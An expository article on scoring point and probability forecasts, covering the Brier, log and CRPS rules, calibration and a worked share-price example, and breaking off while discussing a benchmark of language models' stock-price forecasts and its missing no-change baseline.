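# Point Estimates and Probability Forecasts in the Evaluation of AI Forecasting Systems

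## Point forecasts, probability forecasts and how each is scored

A forecast of an uncertain quantity can take two forms. A point forecast names a single value. A probability forecast says how likely each possible outcome is. Suppose a share trades at $100 today and an investor asks two analysts where it will close a month from now. The first answers "$102". The second answers with a table:

| Closing price | Probability |
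|---|---|
| below $90 | 10% |
| $90 to $100 | 33% |
| $100 to $110 | 35% |
| $110 to $120 | 12% |
| above $120 | 10% |

Both analysts have forecast the same future price, but in different forms, and a formula that scores one form often cannot score the other. Meteorologists and statisticians worked out most of the theory of this scoring in the second half of the twentieth century. It now matters for artificial intelligence because researchers ask language models (AI systems trained on text, which answer in words), time-series models and weather models for both kinds of forecast, and then rank the models. A model's rank depends partly on which kind of forecast it gave and which formula the researchers used.

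### What each kind of forecast leaves open

The second analyst's table is a coarse version of a predictive distribution, the full set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to the possible values of a quantity. Other statements about the price can be worked out from the table, such as the chance of a close above $100, which is 35 + 12 + 10 = 57%. A quantile is the value that the outcome will stay at or below with a stated probability, so the 10% quantile here is $90 and the 90% quantile is $120. The 50% quantile, or median, is $102 if the probability spreads evenly within each band. Two quantiles form a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. The range from $90 to $120 is an 80% prediction interval.

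None of this follows from the forecast "$102". The first analyst may expect the price to land within a dollar of that figure, or may think $60 and $150 are both quite possible. Ziegel's lecture slides, *Proper scoring rules*, state that a single-valued best guess "does not quantify uncertainty". A prediction interval quantifies it only in part, because it doesn't show where in the range the price will probably fall or how far outside the range it might land. Forecasting software has to distinguish these types of forecast, and the manual for sktime, a programming library for time series, notes that people often confuse the different kinds of probabilistic output in practice.

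A probability forecast for a yes/no question can be mistaken for a point forecast because it, too, can be given as a single number. "There is a 70% chance that the company reports a profit" is a complete probability forecast, since the probabilities of the two possible answers must add up to 1 and the 70% therefore fixes the other 30%. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of another software library, scoringrules, defines a probability forecast for a yes/no event as one value between 0 and 1. A forecast is a point forecast if it leaves the probabilities of the other outcomes unstated, as "$102" does.

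The point forecast for a yes/no question would be a bare "yes". Someone can still push that answer through a formula for probabilities by reading it as 100%, but then the formula grades a claim of certainty that the forecaster may never have intended. (And the 57% above is complete only for the question whether the share closes above $100. As a description of the price it says very little.)

### A point forecast as a summary

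A person who says "$102" while knowing that the price could turn out differently has some distribution in mind, however vague, and has reduced it to one number. There are several ways to do this, and the best one depends on the error measure, the formula that compares the point forecast with the outcome.

Take squared error first. Let Y be the uncertain quantity, μ its mean (the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities) and x the point forecast. Writing E for an expected value, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

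E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − μ)²

The expected squared error of a point forecast x is Var(Y) + (x − μ)², where μ is the mean of Y. The variance, Var(Y), is the expected squared distance of Y from μ, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is zero when x = μ, so the mean is the best forecast under squared error.

The median minimizes expected absolute error, |x − Y|. Raising the forecast by one cent adds a cent to the error when the outcome lies below the forecast and removes a cent when it lies above. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error until it reaches the median, where the outcome is equally likely to lie above or below. By the same reasoning, other quantiles are best when the measure penalizes misses on one side more heavily. If it penalizes each dollar of underestimation nine times as much as each dollar of overestimation, the best forecast is the 90%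 quantile.

The mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal, so the choice between them hardly matters, but in a skewed distribution they can be far apart. Suppose a small drug company is waiting for a trial result, and a forecaster believes its share price will close at $90 with probability 60%, $100 with probability 30% and $180 with probability 10%. The mean is $54 + $30 + $18 = $102, while the median is $90.

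| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| $102 (mean) | 696 | $15.60 |
| $90 (median) | 840 | $12.00 |

Which report scores better depends on the measure, although both reports come from the same beliefs. The one that scores better under squared error is a price that the forecaster thinks has no chance of occurring.

Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how badly this can mislead a comparison. He simulated 100,000 days of a very volatile asset and set up competing forecasters. One, a statistician, knew the process that generated the values and reported the true mean for each day. Another, a pessimist, said 0.05 every day without looking at anything. On squared error the statistician won easily, 5.07 to 7.61. On absolute error the pessimist came out ahead, 0.96 to 0.97. The statistician had not lost her skill; she had reported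 the mean to a judge who was grading medians. The median of this skewed asset is only 0.455 of its mean, and when a forecaster with the same knowledge reported that figure instead, the average absolute error dropped to 0.86. (Percentage error, a third common measure, has an oddity of its own that matters for the PriceSeer tests of language models.)

Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" point forecast and then applying "some" error measure "is not a meaningful endeavor". He draws on an observation by the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams that people who receive no guidance may report means, medians, most likely values or something else, and readers cannot tell which. He recommends either announcing the error measure in advance or asking for a named summary, such as the mean, and grading it with a measure that the summary minimises. No such measure exists for some summaries, including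 conditional value-at-risk, a figure popular in finance for the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

### The Brier score and the log score

A probability forecast needs a scoring rule, a formula that assigns a score to the stated probabilities once the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the 70% was neither right nor wrong, so it can't be scored by checking whether it matched the outcome.

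The U.S. Weather Bureau had to deal with this early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing systems for grading weather forecasts tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. For probabilities he saw a way round the problem. Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score in its modern yes/no form is

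Brier score = (p − y)²

and lower is better. A forecaster averages it over many questions. Brier's own formula added up the squared differences for every category, "rain" and "no rain" alike, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern figure for a yes/no event. With three or more categories the sum over all of them is still the form to use.

The other classic rule goes back to Good (1952), in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society that suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

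Log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

With this sign, higher is better and the best possible score is 0. Many authors put a minus sign in front so that lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that both conventions are in use, so readers have to check the direction before comparing published scores.

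| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

The two rules differ most in the last rows. The maximum penalty for a single forecast is 1 under the Brier score. Under the log score, a forecast that is certain and wrong receives an infinite penalty, and the average stays infinite however good later forecasts are. Whether that is desirable depends on what the forecasts are for. An insurer might well want an infinite penalty for wrongly calling an event impossible, but someone running a tournament with a few careless entries probably does not.

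### Proper scoring rules

Both rules are proper, which is the property Brier wanted. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she actually believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, McCarthy gave the first clear statement of the modern idea in 1956.

For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the probability that the forecaster reports. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it fails to happen and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

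q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects how unpredictable the event is and does not depend on the reported probability. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting a probability other than q. It is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If q is 0.7, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.21, one who reports 0.5 expects 0.25, and one who reports 1 expects 0.30.

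The log score passes the same test. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is again highest at p = q.

It is easy to invent a rule that looks just as sensible and fails. Suppose an evaluator awards each forecaster the probability that she gave to the right answer, so that 70% on an event that happens earns 0.7 points, and 70% on an event that does not happen earns 0.3. Higher is better. Let the true probability be 0.7 once more:

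| Reported probability | Expected points |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.0 = 0.70 |

The honest report ranks last in expected points. When q is above one half, expected points increase linearly with p, so a forecaster who thinks an event is barely more likely than not maximizes them by reporting certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the linear score and find the same defect for continuous quantities, where it rewards forecasters for concentrating probability on the values they think most likely.

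Under the linear rule, a forecaster loses |p − y| points, the absolute error of the reported probability. Reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is itself 0 or 1, except at exactly even odds. Reporting the mean minimizes expected squared error, and the mean of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1. Averaging absolute errors, a habit from point forecasting, therefore pushes forecasters towards certainty when they report probabilities.

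Gneiting and Raftery also describe a less obvious flaw in a criterion that statisticians had used to choose between models. The criterion penalizes both error and vagueness, which seems reasonable: it adds the squared distance between the outcome and the mean of the forecaster's distribution to the variance of that distribution. However, the forecaster does best by replacing her distribution with a point forecast at its mean, because this reduces the variance to zero without increasing the squared distance.

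Accuracy is the share of questions on which the answer the forecaster rated most likely turned out to be right. It is proper, because forecasters can't raise their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but it isn't strictly proper. If the true probability is 70%, forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% all get the same score, so accuracy alone can't distinguish between those forecasters.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster always says one in a million while another always says 10%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.010 against 0.018 (lower is better). The second has the better expected log score, −0.127 against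 −0.138 (higher is better), because the log score penalizes the first forecaster so heavily on the rare occasions when the event occurs. Choosing between the rules therefore requires deciding which mistake matters more.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The possible values of a quantity such as a price or a temperature have an order, but the Brier and log scores do not account for it. The scoringrules documentation gives an example with three ordered categories, of which the third occurs. One forecaster had assigned all the probability to the first category and another had assigned it all to the second. Both rules give the two forecasters the same score, although the second forecaster came closer.

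The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes distance into account. Describe the predictive distribution by its cumulative function F(x), the probability that the quantity will turn out at or below x. If y is the value that occurs, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at or below x and 0 otherwise, and the integral runs over all values of x. Lower is better. The formula looks more forbidding than it is. Each threshold x poses a yes/no question, "will the value be at or below x?", and F(x) is the forecaster's probability for yes. The expression under the integral is simply the Brier score for that question, and the CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold.

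The proof that the Brier score is proper extends to the CRPS. If G is the true distribution, the expected Brier score at each threshold x is G(x)(1 − G(x)) + (F(x) − G(x))², by the identity proved above. Integrating over thresholds gives one term that the forecaster cannot change and another that is zero only when F and G agree. The CRPS is therefore strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

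A second way of writing the same score is easier to compute and perhaps easier to grasp:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecaster's distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the value that occurred. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which reduces the penalty for expressing uncertainty. Without this term, the forecaster would do best to put all her probability on the median.

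If a forecast gives even odds to 10 °C and 20 °C and the temperature turns out to be 20 °C, F is 0.5 between the two values, so the integral is 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. The other form gives the same score, because a random draw is on average 5 degrees from the outcome, two random draws are on average 5 degrees apart, and 5 − ½ × 5 = 2.5. The score would also be 2.5 if the temperature had been 10 °C. A forecaster with the same beliefs who gave a point forecast of 15 °C would be off by 5 degrees in either case.

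For a point forecast, both draws are always the same number, so the credit disappears and the CRPS reduces to the absolute error, |x − y|. The CRPS is also in the same unit as the quantity being forecast, such as degrees or dollars. Gneiting and Raftery recommend it partly because it allows point forecasts and probability forecasts to be compared directly on one scale. The comparison treats a point forecast as a claim of certainty, which is less fair to a forecaster who simply gave the number she was asked for than to one who knew the CRPS would be used.

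Researchers disagree about whether closeness deserves credit. The statistician Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist attaches to a small interval around the true value should count. The log score is the only proper rule of that kind, apart from changes of scale and additions that the forecaster cannot influence. It extends to continuous quantities through the probability density, a form that the Metaculus tournaments use. Atmospheric scientists favored giving credit for closeness, and Waghmare and Ziegel report that the CRPS is now the most popular rule in meteorology for quantities on a numerical scale. It has spread to finance, where *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) applies it to forecasts for investment portfolios. The atmospheric scientists seem to be right for most practical purposes, because a forecast that misses by half a degree is more useful than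 one that misses by twenty.

### Calibration and sharpness

A score summarizes a forecaster's record in one number, and two properties, calibration and sharpness, explain most of it. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and 90% prediction intervals contain the outcome about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is, and unlike calibration, it can be measured without knowing the outcomes. Narrow intervals and probabilities near 0% or 100% are sharp.

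A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell people almost nothing. Brier published ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would have matched that frequency exactly without distinguishing wet occasions from dry ones, and would have scored 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts varied from case to case and scored better, at 0.095.

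Sharpness without calibration is worse, because the forecaster is confident and often wrong. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only about half the time when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. Similarly, Chatfield (1998) observes in *Prediction Intervals* that intervals computed from statistical models tend to be too narrow, because a model often forecasts new data less accurately than its fit to the old data would suggest.

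Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) links this goal to scores by showing that, among forecasts that meet a strict form of calibration, being the sharpest is equivalent to achieving the best score. This form of calibration requires that the outcomes following any given forecast distribution have that distribution.

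The 2007 paper also uses a simulation to show how little a calibration check can reveal by itself. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a bell curve centred on zero, then an outcome from a second bell curve centred on μ. An "ideal" forecaster saw μ and reported the second curve. A "climatological" forecaster never saw μ and reported the long-run spread of outcomes every time. An "unfocused" forecaster saw μ but reported a blend of the second curve and a copy of it shifted one unit up or down at random.

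| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The ideal, climatological and unfocused forecasters all pass the coverage check. The climatological forecaster passes because his intervals, though too wide for any particular round, are the right width for the whole run. The unfocused forecaster passes because the biases in his individual forecasts cancel out over the rounds. Only the interval widths and the CRPS distinguish these two from the ideal forecaster, and only the CRPS would also penalize a forecaster whose intervals were narrow and wrong.

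## A worked example: one share price, three forecasters

A share trades at $100, and three forecasters predict its closing price a month from now. A predicts $102. B gives a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $102 and a standard deviation of $8, which puts about two thirds of the probability between $94 and $110. C gives a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of $2, which puts about two thirds of the probability between $100 and $104. The share closes at $97.

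To grade all three on absolute error, an evaluator has to take a single value from each of B's and C's distributions. The median is the right choice for that measure, and both medians are $102, so all three forecasters miss by $5. B had given a 27% chance to a close of $97 or lower and C had given it 0.6%, but this difference doesn't affect their absolute errors. Gneiting proved that grading a distribution on the absolute error of its median is a proper scoring rule. It isn't strictly proper, because the score doesn't depend on the distribution's spread, and B would still have missed by $5 with a stated standard deviation of $50.

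### Putting "$102" through the Brier and log scores

The Brier score, (p − y)², requires the probability of an event. "$102" is not a probability, and A has not named an event. Using 102 as p anyway gives (102 − 0)² = 10,404 if the event does not happen, although the maximum Brier score is 1. Under the log score, A would get ln 102 = 4.62 if the event happens, although the best possible score is 0. If it doesn't happen, the score would be ln(1 − 102) = ln(−101), which is undefined.

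The evaluator therefore has to choose an event, such as "the share closes above $100". B's mean is a quarter of a standard deviation above $100, so B's normal distribution gives the event a probability of 59.9%. C's mean is a full standard deviation above $100, which gives 84.1%. A's forecast implies a probability only if the evaluator reads "$102" as a claim that the price will certainly be $102, in which case the probability is 100%.

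At a share price of $97, the event has not happened, and A gets the worst possible score under both rules. The Brier scores are 1² = 1 for A, 0.599² = 0.36 for B and 0.841² = 0.71 for C. The log scores are ln 0 = −∞ for A, ln 0.401 = −0.91 for B and ln 0.159 = −1.84 for C.

That mark depends on which event the evaluator chooses. If the question had been whether the share would close above $95, A would have had a perfect Brier score of 0 and B would have had 0.04. If it had been whether the share would close above $110, A would again have scored 0 and B would have scored 0.03.

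The log score can also be applied to the price itself, using the forecast's probability density at the closing price. B scores −3.19 and C scores −4.74. A's forecast has no density at $97, so A again scores −∞, but if the share had closed at exactly $102, A's score would have been infinitely good. Rewarding density at a single value can distort a real competition. Gneiting and Raftery describe a forecasting challenge, held for a workshop in Southampton in 2005, in which the outcomes took a limited set of values and the log score encouraged entrants to put artificially high densities on them. Share prices move in whole cents, so a forecaster could try the same approach with them.

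### Putting "$102" through the CRPS

With the CRPS, the evaluator no longer has to pick a threshold, because the score adds up the Brier scores across all of them. If A's forecast of $102 is treated as certain, it gives probability 0 to a close at or below any threshold under $102, and probability 1 for any threshold from $102 upwards. The share closed at $97, so the correct probability is 0 for thresholds below $97 and 1 from $97 upwards. A's Brier score is therefore 1 at thresholds between $97 and $102, and 0 everywhere else. This gives a CRPS of 1 × (102 − 97) = 5, which is A's absolute error. The same reasoning works for any point forecast.

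For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that needs no integration. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with the sign that makes lower scores better, it is

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. For B, z is −0.625 and the bracketed term is 0.385, so the score is 8 × 0.385 = 3.08. For C, z is −2.5, the bracketed term is 1.940 and the score is 3.88.

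| Close at $97 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of a close above $100 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.841 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −∞ | −0.91 | −1.84 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 5 | 3.08 | 3.88 |

### Why one close proves little

B comes first on all three scores for probabilities, but a close at $101 would have changed that. The CRPS would then have been 1.00 for A, 1.92 for B and 0.66 for C, putting C first and B last. The Brier scores would have been 0 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.03 for C. A would have come first on that score because it had in effect given a close above $100 a probability of 100%.

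Such reversals are common even when one forecaster's distribution is exactly right. Suppose B's is. C still has a better CRPS than B whenever the share closes within about $3.56 of $102, which happens 34% of the time, and A beats B about 21% of the time. On the Brier score, A and C both beat B whenever the price ends above $100, which happens 60% of the time. Ranking the forecasters by Brier score wins would therefore put B last, even though B is the best informed. B still has the best average score, because A and C do much worse than B the other 40% of the time.

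The expected scores are the averages over many such months. The table shows them first assuming B's distribution is the true one, then assuming C's is.

| Expected score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, if B is right | 0.401 | 0.240 | 0.299 |
| Log, if B is right | −∞ | −0.67 | −0.84 |
| CRPS, if B is right | 6.38 | 4.51 | 5.45 |
| Brier, if C is right | 0.159 | 0.192 | 0.133 |
| Log, if C is right | −∞ | −0.58 | −0.44 |
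| CRPS, if C is right | 1.60 | 2.07 | 1.13 |

The correct distribution scores best in every row, as it must under a strictly proper rule. But if C is right, A's point estimate of $102 beats B's distribution on both the Brier score and the CRPS. A forecast that states a spread can score worse than one that leaves it out if the spread is too wide.

If B is right, C's expected Brier score is worse by 0.059, but it takes many questions to tell the two apart because the difference on a single question varies much more. C does better by 0.136 when the share closes above $100 and worse by 0.349 when it doesn't, which gives a standard deviation of 0.238. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for ruling out luck, after about 65 independent questions. Questions about 65 different shares on the same day would not be independent, since share prices tend to rise and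 fall together.

### The cost of leaving out the spread

If B is right, A's expected CRPS is 6.38 and B's is 4.51. The ratio is the square root of 2, about 1.41, for any normal distribution.

Let the true distribution be normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. A forecaster who says exactly μ pays the expected absolute error, which for a normal distribution is s√(2/π), or about 0.80s. For a forecaster who reports the true distribution, the second form of the CRPS applies:

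E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are draws from the forecast and Y is the outcome. All three now come from the same distribution, so the two averages are equal and the score is half of E|X − X′|. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean zero and variance 2s². Its average size is therefore √2 × s√(2/π) = 2s/√π, a step that *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) also uses for weather forecasts. Half of that is s/√π, or about 0.56s. Dividing the first forecaster's score by the second's gives

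s√(2/π) ÷ (s/√π) = √2

For a bell curve, a point forecast in exactly the right place thus scores 41% worse than the full distribution, a ratio of 1.41. The ratio is 1.5 for a uniform distribution and 1.33 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the bell curve. It is always between 1 and 2, and equals 2 when the outcome is one of two equally likely values.

What about a forecaster with the right center and the wrong spread? If the stated standard deviation is σ and the true one is s, the same steps give an expected CRPS of

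√(2/π) × √(s² + σ²) − σ/√π

If B is right, C's score is 0.798 × √68 − 1.13 = 5.45, as in the table. A spread half the correct size makes the score 8% worse than the best possible, and a spread twice the correct size makes it 16% worse, compared with 41% for no spread at all. A distribution scores better than the point forecast for any σ between zero and 2√2 (about 2.83) times s, which follows from setting the formula equal to the point forecast's score. B falls outside that range if C is right, because $8 is four times $2. So a rough estimate of the spread is usually much better than none, at least on the CRPS and when the center is right.

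### Turning a point forecast into a distribution

The quickest conversion is the one above, in which the evaluator treats "$102" as certain by setting its uncertainty to zero. Benchmarks that rank both kinds of forecast in one table often do this because it requires no further information.

A second conversion uses A's past errors. Suppose A has been forecasting this share price for years. The evaluator lists how far each close fell from A's forecast and adds each of these errors separately to $102. The result is a predictive distribution, which is the same as B's if the errors were roughly normal, averaged zero and had a standard deviation of $8. A's CRPS for the close at $97 then drops from 5 to 3.08, although A has done nothing new, because the evaluator has added uncertainty estimated from A's record.

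*On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models* (2018) fits the spread by choosing the standard deviation that minimizes the CRPS. For a single miss of $5, that standard deviation is 5/√(ln 2), or about $6, which gives a CRPS of 2.97. This calculation requires knowing the miss, so the spread for the next forecast has to come from many earlier errors.

Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022), in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, tested a more flexible version on weather forecasts. Their method takes an archive of single-valued forecasts and outcomes. For every threshold, it estimates from the archive how often the outcome was at or below it, requiring only that a higher forecast never gives a higher estimate. The method needs no tuning and no access to the model behind the forecasts, and the spread of the distribution can vary with the forecast. They built the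 distributions from data for 2010 to 2016 and tested them on 2017 and 2018, with almost three million temperature forecasts at points around the globe. The single-valued forecasts came from a calendar average, a neural network, and HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

| Temperature three days ahead | CRPS of the single value | CRPS with past errors attached | Ratio |
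|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar average | 2.904 | 2.038 | 1.42 |
| Neural network | 2.365 | 1.671 | 1.42 |
| HRES | 0.998 | 0.736 | 1.36 |

Temperature errors are close to normally distributed, so the theory predicts ratios near 1.41. The table also shows how comparing across columns can mislead. Within each column, the neural network beats the calendar average. But the calendar average with its past errors attached (2.038) beats the neural network without them (2.365), and a reader who saw only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the network predicts temperature less well than the calendar average.

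The simpler method of adding old errors to the new forecast did equally well on temperature. It did worse on daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport, scoring 0.886 against 0.732 for EasyUQ one day ahead, partly because it gave probability to negative rainfall. Cutting off the negative part improved the score only to 0.850. Rain errors are small on dry days and large on wet ones, and a single list of old errors can't reproduce that difference.

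The larger limitation is that past errors may not reflect present uncertainty. Walz and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that resemble weather forecasting, which repeat often and resolve quickly enough to build up a long archive. Economic forecasters have less data. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes how the U.S. Federal Reserve benchmarks its uncertainty against the average errors of private and government forecasters over the previous twenty years. Members of its rate-setting committee then say whether they consider the present more or less uncertain than that benchmark. From October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority said that growth and unemployment were more uncertain than the record implied. In that majority's judgment, an evaluator who applied the historical errors without adjustment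 would have made the distributions too narrow throughout the financial crisis and its aftermath.

Some central banks instead get the spread from a model, by simulating the economy many times with random shocks like those of the past. Reifschneider and Tulip note that this understates the uncertainty in one respect, because economists built the model knowing how past events turned out, and overstates it in another, because the model lacks information that forecasters had at the time. For the Federal Reserve's model, the 70% intervals were about as wide as those from historical errors.

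The remaining option is to go back to A and ask for probabilities, so that the uncertainty comes from the forecaster. This is the only conversion that can use what A knows about this particular month, such as that the company publishes its results next week. But people tend to understate their own uncertainty. According to Reifschneider and Tulip, psychological studies find that this bias is systematic and often large, and that it persists among experts and people who have been thoroughly warned about it. A might well give the same distribution as C.

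Whether that would be an improvement depends on the score used. If B is right, C's expected CRPS of 5.45 is still better than A's 6.38. The log score for the price itself penalizes C much more heavily, with an expected −9.61 for C against −3.50 for B. An evaluator who can should probably both ask for probabilities and keep the error record, because the record shows how far to widen the answers.

### When a point forecast is enough

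Point forecasts remain in use for reasons that a scoring formula doesn't capture. Gneiting lists decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. ECMWF's *A hydrologist's guide to the CRPS* (2025) acknowledges that most decisions in hydrology are still based on single-valued forecasts. A defender can argue that they take little work to make, are easy to read, and are sufficient when the loss from an error is known and fixed in advance.

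In weather forecasting, the computing power required is a strong reason to skip the ensemble but hardly a reason to publish a single number without a distribution. ECMWF's ensemble, the standard way to obtain a distribution there, is a set of 51 runs of the model, 50 of them from slightly altered starting conditions. Walz and colleagues estimate that an ensemble takes 10 to 15 times the computing power of a single run. For temperature three days ahead, the ensemble had a CRPS of 0.696, while the single run with past errors attached had 0.736 and needed almost no extra computation.

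"$102" is shorter than a distribution, but not much shorter than B's forecast written as a prediction interval, "$92 to $112, with 80% probability". A single number is easy to read, but it is also easy to misinterpret. Reifschneider and Tulip warn that the public may expect too much accuracy from forecasts if nobody shows how large past errors have been.

The claim about known costs needs a test with numbers. Suppose a buyer has to purchase one share at next month's close and sets the cash aside today. Each dollar of shortfall costs the buyer 9 cents and each idle dollar costs 1 cent. The best amount to set aside is the 90% quantile, which is $112.25 in B's distribution and $104.56 in C's. If B is right, the expected costs are:

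| Amount set aside | Taken from | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $102.00 | A's forecast | 31.9 cents |
| $104.56 | C's distribution | 23.3 cents |
| $112.25 | B's distribution | 14.0 cents |

A's forecast costs the buyer more than twice as much as B's, but A could object that nobody had explained the costs. If the buyer had described them first, and if A shared B's view of the share, A would have answered "$112.25". The buyer would gain nothing from seeing the rest of the distribution, so this defense of point forecasts holds when there is one user whose costs the forecaster knows.

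It fails once there is a second user, such as a seller who is counting on the proceeds of one share and loses 9 cents for every dollar of shortfall and 1 cent for every dollar of surplus. The seller needs the 10% quantile, $91.75. Planning on $112.25 would have an expected cost of 96 cents, compared with 14 cents for $91.75. The seller can't work out $91.75 from $112.25 without knowing the spread. With B's distribution, the buyer and the seller can each find the quantile they need, and a third person can find the chance of a close above $120.

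A human forecaster still has to think about uncertainty when the cost is announced in advance. Forecaster A needs at least a rough distribution to arrive at $112.25. A statistical model can skip this step, because quantile regression fits the 90% quantile directly to past data, but the model has to be refitted whenever the costs change.

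## Language models asked for a share price: PriceSeer

*PriceSeer* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models much the same task as forecaster A, predicting a share's closing price from its history. The test covered 110 US shares from 11 industries. For each share, a model received 249 trading days of prices and volumes, ending around 7 November 2025, and returned a single price for each of 3, 5 and 10 trading days ahead. All six models were released before that date, so none could have memorized the answers.

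Liang and colleagues graded the answers by relative error and hit rate. The relative error is the distance between the forecast and the actual price, divided by the actual price. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that got the direction of the move right.

| Model | Error, 3 days | Hit rate | Error, 5 days | Hit rate | Error, 10 days | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.17% | 0.70 | 2.82% | 0.52 | 5.04% | 0.46 |
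| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.66% | 0.54 | 3.10% | 0.53 | 5.18% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.14% | 0.69 | 2.68% | 0.51 | 5.10% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.58% | 0.47 | 2.85% | 0.51 | 4.70% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 2.27% | 0.62 | 2.53% | 0.57 | 4.30% | 0.57 |
| o3 | 2.28% | 0.58 | 2.82% | 0.54 | 4.60% | 0.50 |
| Average | 2.35% | 0.60 | 2.80% | 0.53 | 4.82% | 0.51 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest error at three days, and GPT-5 had the smallest at five and ten. At ten days, DeepSeek-R1 had the largest error of the six models but the best hit rate. Liang and colleagues conclude that the average hit rates demonstrate "the potential in predicting stock price trends towards substantial profits".

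### The missing no-change forecast

Share prices don't usually move far in three days, so an error of 2.14% may not be as small as it sounds. The natural comparison is with a no-change forecast, which predicts that the price will stay at its latest known value. Liang and colleagues don't report one and compare the six language models only with each other.

The omission matters because the no-change forecast is hard to beat for shares. If prices follow a random walk, past prices don't help predict the next move, and the best forecast is the latest price plus a small allowance for long-run growth. Researchers have long disagreed about whether prices do follow a random walk. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) takes the pragmatic view that markets alternate between periods that look like a random walk and periods that are more predictable.

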